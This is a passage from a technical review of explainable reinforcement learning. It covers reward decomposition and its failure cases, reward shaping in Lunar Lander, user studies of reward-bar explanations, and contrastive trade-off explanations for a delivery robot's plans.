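The 2018 version of the MSX had only the positive half. Erwig and colleagues computed it for every pair of actions in the fruit grid under an optimal policy. It could have contained from zero to eight reward types, and in the vast majority of cases it contained one. But some of these comparisons may have been close. In one example, a single fruit worth 0.14 outweighs disadvantages of about 0.12. These numbers are learned estimates, and an error of a few hundredths would be enough to change the answer.

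An MSX is usually shorter than an MSE because it compares the chosen action with only one alternative and uses the program's actual estimates for the reasons against instead of assuming the worst. If every bar is positive, both halves of the MSX are empty, which means the chosen action is at least as good for every type of reward. The MSX would be empty in the Waterloo example, so a student who wanted to know how much better the recommended courses were would need the full RDX.

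### An agent stuck at a wall

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three rules on Cliffworld, a grid small enough to compute the correct component values exactly. Falling off a cliff loses the agent 10 points, gold bars are worth 10, one treasure chest is worth 1 and another is worth 15. Cliffs, monsters and treasure end the episode. The best policy goes round a range of cliffs to the larger treasure while avoiding the monster.

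The neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA learned this policy, and their component values ended up very close to the correct ones. The flaw in drSARSA made little difference here, even though the program was still exploring on 10% of its steps at the end of training. HRA never learned the policy, and its component values stayed far from those of the policy it was following.

In a cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent tried to move right, hit a wall, and stayed where it was, repeating this until the episode ran out. Someone who knew the reward function would have expected it to move up and take the treasure. The cause was visible in the component values. HRA's estimates for treasure were similar to those of the other two programs, but it also predicted gold for each of the three moves that didn't end the episode.

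The gold and treasure values are each calculated as if the agent will go for that reward next. Moving up ends the episode, so it earns only the treasure. Moving right leaves the agent in the same cell and seems to keep both rewards available. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting one step reduces the value of a treasure of 15 by only 0.15, so almost any predicted gold makes waiting look better. The values are the same at the next step, so the agent waits again.

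In one sense, HRA's bars correctly explain the move, since the agent moved right because these numbers had the highest sum. But they are useless as a forecast, because the agent will get neither the gold nor the treasure. Once drQ has converged, the numbers that select the action are also correct forecasts of what the agent will receive.

### Lunar Lander

The second test was Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft. At each step, the agent fires the main engine, fires one of two side engines, or does nothing. It gains 100 points for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash. Firing an engine carries a small fuel penalty. The remaining rewards are shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning before the agent has managed to land. The agent receives them for approaching the landing pad, slowing down, staying upright and touching the ground with the craft's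 legs.

The drQ and drSARSA agents learned to land consistently, while the HRA agent got worse with training and, in effect, ended up crashing on purpose, by either toppling over or flying out of the frame. Its RDX for doing nothing rather than firing the main engine showed advantages in fuel, speed and stability. The penalties for all three stop when the episode ends.

The component values also exposed a numerical fault. Juozapaitis and colleagues expected the values for the speed penalty always to be negative, but HRA predicted large positive ones. They traced this to Adam, the widely used algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. Early in training, Adam could push an estimate slightly above zero, and later updates amplified the error. This would have been very hard to notice if the agent had predicted only a single total value. MacGlashan and colleagues later saw crash predictions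 drift around zero in the same environment. Forcing these predictions to stay negative did not help the agent learn, but it made them easier to interpret.

The drQ agent, which landed well, surprised Juozapaitis and colleagues most. In a typical state near the landing pad, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and for distance from the pad, although they had expected the danger of crashing to determine the choice. They found the same pattern at other decision points and concluded that shaping governed the policy almost entirely.

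This matters for an audit because designers often treat shaping as a training aid that doesn't change the agent's ultimate goal. Whether that is true of Lunar Lander depends on how its shaping rewards work.

### Shaping that cancels out

Careless shaping can certainly change an agent's behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides explain the remedy that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a potential, $\Phi$, which measures how promising it is, and rewards a move from $s$ to $s'$ with

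$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the initial and final states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left.

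Suppose a craft is in a state with potential −50 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. One action takes it to a state with potential −40 and another to a state with potential −60, and in both cases the episode ends on the following step. The first action earns 0.99 × (−40) + 50 = 10.4 immediately and 40 on the next step (39.6 after discounting), for a total of 50. The second earns −9.4 immediately and 60 on the next step (59.4 after discounting), which also totals 50.

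The agent chooses between all its actions in the same state, $s_0$, so shaping adds the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to each action's Q-value. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, including bad ones. In an RDX, the two amounts cancel, so the shaping bar is exactly zero. Splitting the potential into distance, speed and tilt makes no difference, because each part is itself a potential, so its bar is also zero. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this kind of shaping has the same effect on a Q-learning program as adding the potentials to its initial Q-values. It can speed up learning without changing the program's objective.

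So if Lunar Lander used potential-based shaping with the agent's discount factor, and the agent had learned accurate values, shaping couldn't have dominated any of the agent's explanations. Since it did dominate at least one, either the shaping was of another kind or the learned values were inaccurate.

### What Lunar Lander's code does

The simulator's source file, *lunar_lander.py*, by Oleg Klimov, computes a potential equal to −100 times the distance from the pad, minus 100 times the speed, minus 100 times the tilt, plus 10 for each leg on the ground. But its reward differs from the formula of Ng and colleagues in two ways. The reward for each step is $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, without the discount factor. And on the last step, the program replaces the entire reward with +100 or −100, which removes the final shaping reward that would have offset the earlier ones.

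For an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards then add up to

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{N-2}\gamma^{t-1}\,\Phi(s_t) + \gamma^{N-2}\,\Phi(s_{N-1})$$

The first term still cancels from an RDX, but the other two depend on what the agent does. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the middle term adds 1% of the potential of each state along the way, which penalizes the agent at every step for being far away, fast or tilted. The last term rewards the agent for being in a promising state just before the episode ends. In the example above, the two actions now have shaping totals of +10 and −10, so the RDX has a shaping bar of 20 instead of zero.

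*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can reverse an agent's decision. In its example, an agent can end an episode in a state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the shaped rewards are 990 and 109.9, so the agent prefers the state with a reward of 0. Grześ proves that setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends prevents this.

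Juozapaitis and colleagues altered the simulator slightly to expose the components, and their version may differ from the published file in other details. If the shaping worked the same way, it was part of what their agent was optimising, and their large bars could be accurate. At the start of a flight, the distance term alone puts the potential at about −141, and a craft standing on the pad has a potential of about +20, so the descent earns roughly 160 points in shaping before discounting, compared with 100 for the landing. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the simulator waits many steps after touchdown before awarding the landing bonus, and at a discount factor of 0.99 a bonus 100 steps away counts for only 37 points.

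However, the RDX doesn't show that the crash penalty has little influence on the policy as a whole. An RDX measures the effect of changing the action for one step, which lasts a fiftieth of a second in this simulator, and then following the trained policy again. A good policy can usually correct such a brief mistake, so the probability of a crash may hardly change. If it rises by 0.1 percentage points, the crash bar is 0.1 points. The same short burst immediately changes the craft's speed, and therefore the shaping reward. To find out how much the crash penalty influences the policy, a designer would have to train another agent without it and compare the two.

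Juozapaitis and colleagues also believed that their approach was the only way to discover that shaping dominated. Someone reading the code could discover that shaping can affect decisions, but not how much it affects a particular one.

### Measuring influence when actions are continuous

An RDX compares two actions, which is awkward when the agent can set a throttle to any value between 0 and 1. MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI instead measure a component's influence by removing it from the total and computing how much the direction and size of the next improvement to the action would change. Because the components' values sum to the total, this change depends only on how steeply the removed component's value rises or falls as the action changes. A component can have a large value but almost no influence if the agent will get nearly the same amount of that reward whatever it does.

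They averaged this measure over ten training runs in a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine controls. The shaping components for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout, which they describe as a possible overreliance on shaping. The crash penalty's influence started high and then fell. These results broadly agree with the earlier finding, but this measure is also based on small changes to a single action, so it has the same limitation.

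MacGlashan and colleagues used the components to repair agents as well as to describe them. An agent learning to walk on two legs over obstacles tended to stand still early in training. The penalty for falling influenced it much more than the reward for moving forward. They started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, and the agent made significantly more progress early on. In Lunar Lander, they noticed that the predicted landing bonus stayed flat after touchdown, even though the bonus was getting closer. Nothing in the agent's input changed during the wait, so it couldn't tell how long it had been on the ground. Adding a timer to the input made the prediction much more accurate.

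In these examples, developers found faults in agents they had built themselves, and Juozapaitis and colleagues likewise aimed their interface at experts first. A developer still can't predict the effect of new weights just by reweighting the component values, because those values describe one trained policy. After retraining with the new weights, the agent might behave differently everywhere.

### The choice of components

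The designer has to supply the components of an RDX because the program doesn't discover them. Van Seijen and colleagues note that any reward function can be split in infinitely many ways. The choice of split changes the agent's explanations but not its total Q-values.

In the grid example, grouping the rewards differently changes the explanation, even though each version is arithmetically correct. Suppose the designer had treated treasure and gold as one component called "loot". Its bar would be 4 − 5 = −1, and the other bars would stay at +3 for the cliff, +1 for fuel and −1 for the monster. The disadvantage is now 2, so the cliff alone is sufficient. An agent that was giving up gold for treasure now appears cautious, as if it mainly wants to avoid a fall. If the designer had also merged the cliff with the loot and the monster with the fuel, the bars would be +2 and 0, and there would be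 no disadvantage.

A split is useful for an audit if it puts things that people might want to trade off differently into separate components. A designer who hasn't thought of a conflict may well have put both sides of it in the same component, where no bar will show it.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to split the reward by type. One model reads the code of the reward function, identifies its meaningful parts and rewrites the code to return them separately. A second model checks the result, and a third helps correct any errors. The system then simulates the future with and without a given change of action and adds up the rewards of each type. The agent needs no retraining, but the method requires a simulator. Kim and colleagues tried it on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in a set of connected tanks at the right levels.

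Their system chose the right explanation tool for 96.7% of users' questions, but this figure doesn't measure how good the splits are. It is easy to check that the new components add up to the old reward, but infinitely many splits pass that check. Whether the components are the ones that matter to the user is still a matter of judgement, now left to the language model instead of the designer.

### What lies behind a bar

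A bar shows the size of an advantage and the type of reward it comes from. It doesn't show which events produce the advantage, and the type of reward can suggest the wrong cause.

The fruit grid shows how this happens. In the code that Erwig and colleagues print, a fruit is worth 2 points, and a lightning strike costs only 1 but ends the game. Suppose three fruits are left, the agent will collect them all if it survives, and moving up carries a 10% higher risk of being struck immediately than moving right. Ignoring discounting, the lightning bar in favour of moving right is 0.1, while the three fruit bars add up to 0.6, because an agent that is struck collects no more fruit. Someone reading the chart would conclude that the agent moved right for the fruit, although the two moves differed only in their lightning risk. That reader would then predict the agent's behaviour wrongly if the storm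 moved.

Saulières lists six works that combine reward decomposition with another kind of explanation. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split an action's expected outcomes by when they will happen. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, look for the parts of the current state that each reward depends on. They object that reward bars are single numbers that don't show what the agent is responding to.

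Lu and colleagues' test cases include the video game Gopher, in which a farmer protects carrots and earns a reward of 0.8 for hitting a gopher or 0.15 for filling its holes. They first used a standard technique to highlight the parts of the screen that most affected the value for filling holes in an agent with ordinary component values. The technique highlighted the scoreboard, which changes because the farmer has filled a hole.

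Their main method, R-Mask, trains a network to produce a mask for each reward component. Each mask hides part of the agent's internal representation of the screen. Training pushes the mask to leave just enough visible to predict that component's reward, and to overlap as little as possible with what the other masks leave visible. In Gopher, the masks picked out the farmer and the gopher. R-Mask can also infer the components from the total reward alone, but then a person has to look at the masks to decide what each component means.

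Lu and colleagues tested the masks by counting how often the agent would choose the same action if it had only the visible parts. It did so about 85% of the time in Gopher and 66% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, so roughly a third of the decisions there depended on something the masks hid. When the masks didn't have to be small and separate, the figure for Ms. Pac-Man rose to 88%, but they hid very little. Lu and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to rewards that depend on one another. In their version of the game, eating an energy pill earns 1 point but also makes the ghosts edible for a short time, at 5 points each. The value of moving towards a pill can therefore appear mainly in the bar for ghosts.

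## What non-experts learned from reward bars

The developers who used reward bars to find faults in their agents already knew how those agents worked. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the bars helped people with no training in AI describe an agent and predict its next action. People who saw the bars wrote better descriptions, but they didn't make better predictions overall. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports the same experiment in more detail, including how participants arrived at their predictions.

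### A game with four targets

The participants were 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course and weren't majoring in computer science. About half studied engineering, and 78% had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. Anderson and colleagues built a simplified strategy game because commercial games offer so many possible actions that viewers notice different ones.

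The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, which contain objects such as forts, cities and other tanks. At each decision point, it has to attack one of these objects. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies suffer damage. Once it destroys something, it moves to a new map with whatever health it has left. Attacking a large fort may therefore earn more points now but leave the tank too weak to earn many later.

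Each two-hour session fell at random into one of four conditions, which gave groups of 30 to 32 people:

- The control group saw the map, the agent's action and the score.
- The saliency group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values.
- The rewards group saw reward bars instead, six for each of the four possible targets.
- The last group saw both kinds of explanation.

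A program made the saliency maps by changing one property of one object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30%. The more this changed the agent's value, the brighter the object appeared. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues had already used such maps to expose a hidden fault in an agent that played Breakout, a game of hitting a ball at bricks. The agent relied on hint pixels they had added to the screen. After watching ordinary videos, 67.7% of respondents thought it mainly used the ball, while 67.7% identified the hint pixels with saliency maps.

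In the strategy game, participants worked through 14 decisions. For each one, they first saw only the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. Then they saw what the agent did, along with their group's explanation. They never had a decision's bars when predicting it, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier bars to a new map. After the last decision, they described the agent's method in writing.

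### Describing the agent

Anderson and colleagues scored the descriptions out of 100, with 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it maximises its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. They gave small bonuses for subtler insights and deducted points for misconceptions.

The group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group (p = .005). The published analysis implies a gap of about 23 points, with a standard deviation of about 31 within groups. Overall, participants who saw reward bars also scored significantly higher on average than those who didn't (p = .0123). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the .05 level (p = .0858).

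The group with both bars and saliency maps had more detailed saliency maps than the group with saliency maps alone. They could look at a separate set for each type of reward, while the saliency group had a single set for the agent's overall choice. Because of this difference, the results don't establish that bars and saliency maps work best together.

Four of the ideas that people mentioned varied between the groups in interesting ways:

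| Idea in the description | People who mentioned it | How many of them had seen the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises its score | 46 | 36 saw bars |
| It considers future rewards | 13 | 9 saw bars |
| It overestimates future harm to its allies | 8 | 8 saw bars |
| It behaves differently when close to death | 15 | 10 saw saliency maps |

Half the participants saw bars and about half saw saliency maps, so the results in the second and fourth rows could easily be due to chance. The difference in the first row is large. About 58% of the people who saw bars wrote that the agent maximises its score, compared with 16% of the others. This idea was worth 25 points, so it alone gave the people who saw bars an average lead of about 10 points. Their total lead was roughly 14 points, if scores varied about as much in all four groups.

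However, the tutorial had described the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", so much of the improvement may come from people repeating what they had just learned about the chart.

The third row is better evidence that the bars taught people something. The agent's bars showed large penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking an enemy, although after training it never seemed to attack an ally if it had any other option. These penalties were left over from the random attacks it made while learning with SARSA. If the bars had made no difference, the chance that all eight people who noticed this would come from the groups with bars is less than 1 in 250. (Anderson and colleagues did pick this idea out of 18 as especially revealing, which weakens the statistic.)

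People without bars had little chance of finding this flaw, because it lies in the agent's estimates and is hard to see in its behaviour. But 54 of the 62 people who saw the bars didn't mention it, even though help finding such flaws is one of the main things an auditor would want from an explanation.

People who saw the bars also rated the task as significantly more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps (p = .007). But the bars may have made up for a lack of experience with strategy games. Without bars, people who had played such games tended to write better descriptions, with correlations of 0.44 in the control group and 0.31 in the saliency group. The correlations were −0.02 with bars alone and −0.19 with bars and saliency maps.

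### Predicting the next target

Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and Anderson and colleagues found no sign that any group improved over time. For four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, which left little room for explanations to help.

No group did better on counter-intuitive choices than the 25% expected from guessing. In two of these cases, the agent faced several similar enemies and attacked one that was neither the strongest nor the weakest. Everyone in the rewards group got one of these decisions wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health affected its choices.

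The agent also surprised people by attacking a fort while an enemy tank threatened one of its allies. People without bars often expected it to defend the ally. It ignored enemy tanks unless they were the only enemies on the map, and none of the six reward types referred to tanks. At all three decisions involving an enemy tank, both groups with bars predicted better than both groups without them, though accuracy was low at two of the three. Some people with bars explained that destroying a fort would earn more points.

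At three other decisions, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. People with both explanations seem to have had too much to process. They ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

At one of these decisions, a person in the control group predicted the target correctly from a mistaken mental model, choosing it "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". In general, the agent preferred healthy targets, and participants' descriptions lost points if they expressed the belief that it picked weak ones.

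Scoring predictions only as right or wrong might have hidden a benefit of the explanations. For example, the agent's four Q-values at the first decision were 31, −28, −284 and −313. A prediction of the second-best target was off by 59 points and a prediction of the third-best by 315, but both counted as equally wrong. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues reanalysed the data, giving partial credit for closer predictions. They still found no significant difference between the groups, whether they measured errors by rank (p = .59) or by value (p = .87). But with about 31 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

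Koujalgi and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which 86 people predicted an agent's moves in a game like tic-tac-toe with 36 squares. The explanations showed the agent's score for each square, without splitting it by type of reward. Of the four moves, three were so hard to predict that at most 10 people got each one right, and the other was so easy that 80 did. With partial credit, the only significant difference was on the first move, where people who saw a particular pair of displays made worse predictions than the rest (p = .0423).

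### Why better descriptions didn't bring better predictions

Someone can learn from a single chart that the agent maximises its expected score, which it does on every map. To predict its next target on a new map, they also have to estimate the score for each object there, and the earlier bars show these scores only for earlier maps. Predicting the delivery robot's route poses the same problem.

Many participants tried to work around this by imagining the next chart. Anderson and colleagues report that people did so for an average of 3.5 of their 14 predictions in the rewards group, 3.3 in the group with both explanations, and 1.0 in the saliency group. One person in the rewards group chose a target because it would bring the most damage and destruction rewards.

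But the real bars depend on what is on the map, so a person has to read the map well to imagine the chart accurately. The rewards group seems to have paid less attention to the map. They cited the current map for an average of 9.1 predictions, compared with 11.6 in the control group, and did so significantly less often than the other groups. They may have spent too much of their limited time on the bars.

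The average also combines situations where the bars helped with ones where they didn't. The bars seem to have helped people understand how the agent treated tanks, which depended on how it weighed one reward against another. They were less useful when the agent's choice depended on the tank's health. Anderson and colleagues conclude that it "remains unclear" whether the bars helped people predict the agent's actions.

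### Judging what an agent prefers

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people which rewards an agent prioritised, rather than what it would do next. They tested reward bars together with behaviour summaries, which are selected scenes showing how an agent acts.

The summaries came from a method that Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed to help people judge agents without watching hours of uneventful footage. A program runs the agent many times and measures the importance of each state it visits:

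$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

A state's importance is the difference in value between its best and worst actions. If the best action is worth 50 and the worst is worth 48, the importance is 2 and the choice hardly matters. If the worst is worth 10, the importance is 40. The summary consists of short clips around the most important states. Because these states can look alike, a second version compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important. Amir and Amir asked people to choose an agent to play Ms. Pac-Man on their behalf. People who saw these summaries were significantly more likely to choose the better player than people who saw random clips or the first few clips of a game.

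Septon and colleagues ran two online experiments, one with 127 people and a simulated car on a highway, and one with 159 people and Ms. Pac-Man. The car earned rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. Four versions of the driving agent were trained with different weights on these rewards. For each pair of rewards, participants judged which one the agent prioritized, or whether it treated both equally. They saw scenes chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars.

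In both experiments, people with reward bars identified the agents' preferences significantly better than people without them (p between .014 and .018 in the driving experiment, and p < .001 in Ms. Pac-Man). The groups also differed in that people with bars saw still images while the others watched videos. HIGHLIGHTS summaries without bars helped in Ms. Pac-Man (p = .002) but made no significant difference in the driving experiment. Among people with bars, using HIGHLIGHTS to choose the scenes gave no significant overall gain in either experiment.

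Septon and colleagues think HIGHLIGHTS may still help when an agent's preferences are close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw reward bars compared these preferences correctly 55% of the time when HIGHLIGHTS chose the scenes and 44% when the scenes were random, but the confidence intervals overlap considerably. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents valued eating ghosts only slightly more than eating ordinary pills. Even the best group got this comparison right 31% of the time, slightly less than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

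### Showing what would have happened

Reward bars show how much reward an agent expects, but not what the agent will do to get it. Saulières counts 10 works that explain an action by its expected rewards and 16 that explain it by the states that will follow. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) combined the two approaches for the driving agents.

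Their method, COViz, answers a contrastive question by showing what would have followed the foil:

1. In each state, the program finds the action with the second-highest Q-value.
2. It makes the agent take that action once, then lets it follow its usual policy for a few more steps.
3. It plays this alternative and the actual outcome in the same video, with a red rectangle for the car that took the second-best action.

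For a summary, the program picks the scenes where the value of the last state differs most between versions. Amitai and Amir had used a similar display in *I Don't Think So* (2021) to compare two agents. They pointed out that separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries can make a good agent and a bad one look alike if both act the same way in the most important states.

Amitai and colleagues ran two experiments in which people judged the preferences of three driving agents. In the first, each of 115 people saw one kind of explanation. In the second, each of 49 people saw three kinds. The table gives the average share of correct answers:

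| Explanation | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both experiments (p < .001). In the second experiment, people always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but practice can't explain the result of the first.

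The cause of the gain is less clear. As Amitai and colleagues describe the materials, people given only bars saw them for the chosen action, while people given bars and videos saw bars for both the chosen action and the alternative. So some of the gain may come from comparing two sets of bars, which is the purpose of an RDX, rather than from the videos. An experiment that gave both groups the same bars could settle this.

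In a further experiment with randomly chosen scenes, all the explanations worked when the scenes were informative. In less informative scenes, people given only one kind of explanation did worse than chance, while those given the combination still did better. COViz has particular trouble when an agent can easily undo a single action. Amitai and colleagues first tried choosing scenes by differences in Q-values, but the car returned to its original path so quickly that the two outcomes looked almost identical.

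People didn't necessarily prefer the explanation that helped them most. In the second experiment, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last, which one participant called "too confusing".

### Reading a preference from a chart

People can more easily identify an agent's top-priority reward when a chart shows how much of each reward it expects. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have been "too suited" to their task. In Ms. Pac-Man, they determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars display, so a high score in that experiment may show little more than an ability to read a bar chart.

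The driving experiments required more inference because the correct answers came from the weights in the reward function, while the bars show expected totals. Suppose an agent earns 8 points each time it speeds up and 5 each time it changes lanes, and expects to speed up three more times and change lanes six more times. Ignoring discounting, the bars are 24 for speed and 30 for lane changes, so the taller bar belongs to the reward with the smaller weight. To recover the weights, a person also has to know how often the agent does each. This may be one reason bars alone led to only 45% correct answers in the first COViz experiment, and why adding videos might help.

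HRA's bars can also be wrong about the rewards that the agent will actually receive, as with the agent stuck at the wall in Cliffworld. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, and Amitai and colleagues describe the same architecture. Neither study asked people to predict what the agent would do, so neither would have detected any resulting misunderstanding.

Recognising a displayed preference is still useful for an audit, such as checking that a car values the right-hand lane above speed. But this is a small part of understanding the agent, and people can do it without being able to predict how the car will behave in new traffic. To test whether they can make such predictions, researchers would have to remove the bars and ask about a new situation, as Anderson and colleagues did.

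An audit also depends on which preferences the chart includes. In the driving experiments, the bars and the questions covered only the three positive rewards. Every agent lost 3 points for a crash, plus any later rewards it missed because the episode ended. One agent earned 8 points for speeding up. A participant could have answered every question about that agent correctly without learning how small its crash penalty was.

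## A navigation robot that explains its trade-offs

Reward bars compare single actions, but a person who sends a robot across a building probably cares more about the whole trip. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan's *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning* (2018) proposed explaining a plan by comparing it with other complete plans, and demonstrated the idea on a mobile robot. Their *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) gave a method for computing these alternatives and tested whether the explanations helped people judge if the robot's plan was the best one for them.

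The robot delivers packages in an office building. Its objectives are to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and stay out of areas that people occupy. Its map marks sparse and dense obstacles, as well as public, semi-private and private areas. It can drive at full or half speed, and it risks a collision when it passes obstacles at full speed.

### Weighted costs and Pareto-optimal plans

The planner turns the three objectives into one cost by giving each a positive weight and adding them up:

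$$C(s,a) = \sum_i k_i\, q_i(s,a)$$

$q_i(s,a)$ is the expected amount of objective $i$, such as minutes of travel, that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $k_i$ is the objective's weight. The expected cost of a whole plan is the same weighted sum of the plan's expected totals for each objective.

Suppose a building has four routes, and the robot's weights are 1 for each minute and 15 for each collision (leaving out intrusiveness for now):

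| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 0.6 | 13 |
| Middle | 7 | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| Quiet | 8 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| Long | 9 | 0.3 | 13.5 |

A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is better on one objective without being worse on another. Three of the four routes are Pareto-optimal. The long route isn't, because the quiet route is both faster and safer. A planner with positive weights always picks a Pareto-optimal plan, since any plan that beat its choice on one objective and matched it on the rest would have a lower cost. The weights determine which Pareto-optimal plan it picks, which here is the quiet route.

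### Describing the robot's own plan

The explanation begins with the plan's expected result on each objective. The program gives travel time in minutes, because time has a standard unit, and gives the expected number of collisions, which are events.

Intrusiveness has no unit. The designer assigns a penalty to each degree of intrusion and the planner minimises the total, but a total of 4 penalty points would mean nothing to the people in the building. Sukkerd and colleagues instead report how often each degree of intrusion is expected to occur. One of their examples describes a robot that will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two.

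These counts are easy to picture, but they leave out the penalties. If the penalty is 1 point for entering a semi-private area and 3 points for entering a private one, the planner prefers two semi-private areas to one private area. If the penalty for the private area is only 1.5 points, the preference reverses. Someone who reads the counts for a single plan can't tell which of these penalties the designer chose.

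### Finding a better plan for each objective

The program next looks for alternatives. For each objective, it sets a limit somewhat below the value that the robot's plan achieves and searches for the best plan within that limit. During this search it gives that objective a small weight, because the limit already guarantees an improvement. Every weight is still above zero, so the search can't return a plan if another plan is better on one objective and no worse on the others. That other plan would also meet the limit and have a lower weighted total.

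The robot chose the quiet route, which takes 8 minutes. If the program limits travel time to 7.5 minutes and lowers the weight on time from 1 to 0.1, the weighted total is 0.7 + 7.5 = 8.2 for the middle route and 0.4 + 9 = 9.4 for the direct route. The program selects the middle route as the faster alternative because its total is lower. No route has fewer expected collisions than the quiet one, so there is no safer alternative to show.

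A real building has far too many plans to list, and Sukkerd and colleagues find the alternative with a mixed-integer linear program. Its main variables, $x_{sa}$, are the expected number of times that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. These are undiscounted versions of the occupancy frequencies in the Waterloo planner's explanations. The program looks for the values of $x_{sa}$ with the lowest total cost that satisfy the following conditions:

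- The robot leaves every intermediate state as often as it enters it. It leaves the starting state once more than it enters it, and it arrives at the goal exactly once.
- Each action in each state has a switch, $\Delta_{sa}$, that is either 0 or 1. At most one switch per state can be 1, and an action whose switch is 0 must have a count of zero.
- The expected total for the objective that the program is trying to improve stays within the limit.

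The first condition makes sure the counts describe trips the robot could make. The switches, which are the "integer" part of the program, force the robot to take the same action every time it is in a given state.

Without the switches, the standard method would often produce a randomized plan. With a limit of 7.5 minutes, the robot would take the quiet route with probability 7/8 and the direct route with probability 1/8. This averages 7.5 minutes and 0.16 collisions, which looks much better than the middle route. But the robot makes this delivery only once, and the trip takes either 8 minutes or 4. Sukkerd and colleagues rule out randomized plans for this reason, and because plans without randomness are easier to describe.

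The choice affects which plans count as Pareto-optimal. In an example from *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026), five options all look Pareto-optimal when compared in pairs, but random mixtures of the others beat two of them. Similarly, neither the direct route nor the quiet route beats the middle route on both time and collisions, but flipping a coin between them does, with an average of 6 minutes and 0.35 collisions.

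The designer also has to decide how far below the current value to set the limit. If the limit is too close, the alternative may be almost identical to the robot's plan, and the user will learn little about the trade-off. If it is too far below, there may be no plan that meets it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore describe a soft limit, which a plan can exceed with a penalty, as long as the plan does no worse than the robot's on that objective. They leave the limit and penalty to whoever applies the method.

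### Putting the trade-off into words

The program describes each alternative with a template: "I could improve this objective by this much by following that plan, but the plan would worsen these others by this much, and the gain is not worth the loss." A drawing on the map shows the alternative route. If no plan improves on an objective, the program reports that the objective already has its best possible value.

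*Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) gives a complete example. The robot's route takes 5 minutes, has 0.2 expected collisions, and is somewhat intrusive. Another route would take 4 minutes but have 0.4 expected collisions and be very intrusive. The robot rejects it because the minute saved isn't worth the extra collisions and intrusion.

An explanation like this can narrow down the robot's weights without stating them, just as the choice of corridor B put a lower limit on the penalty for a collision. When saving a minute would make two objectives worse, as in Garlan's example, the user learns only that the two losses together outweigh the minute saved.

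### Judging a plan with an assigned preference

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on 106 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant received a list of prices to use as their own preference, such as $1 for each second of travel, and other prices for collisions and intrusiveness. They then saw three maps, each with a route the robot proposed, judged whether each route was the best available at those prices, and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

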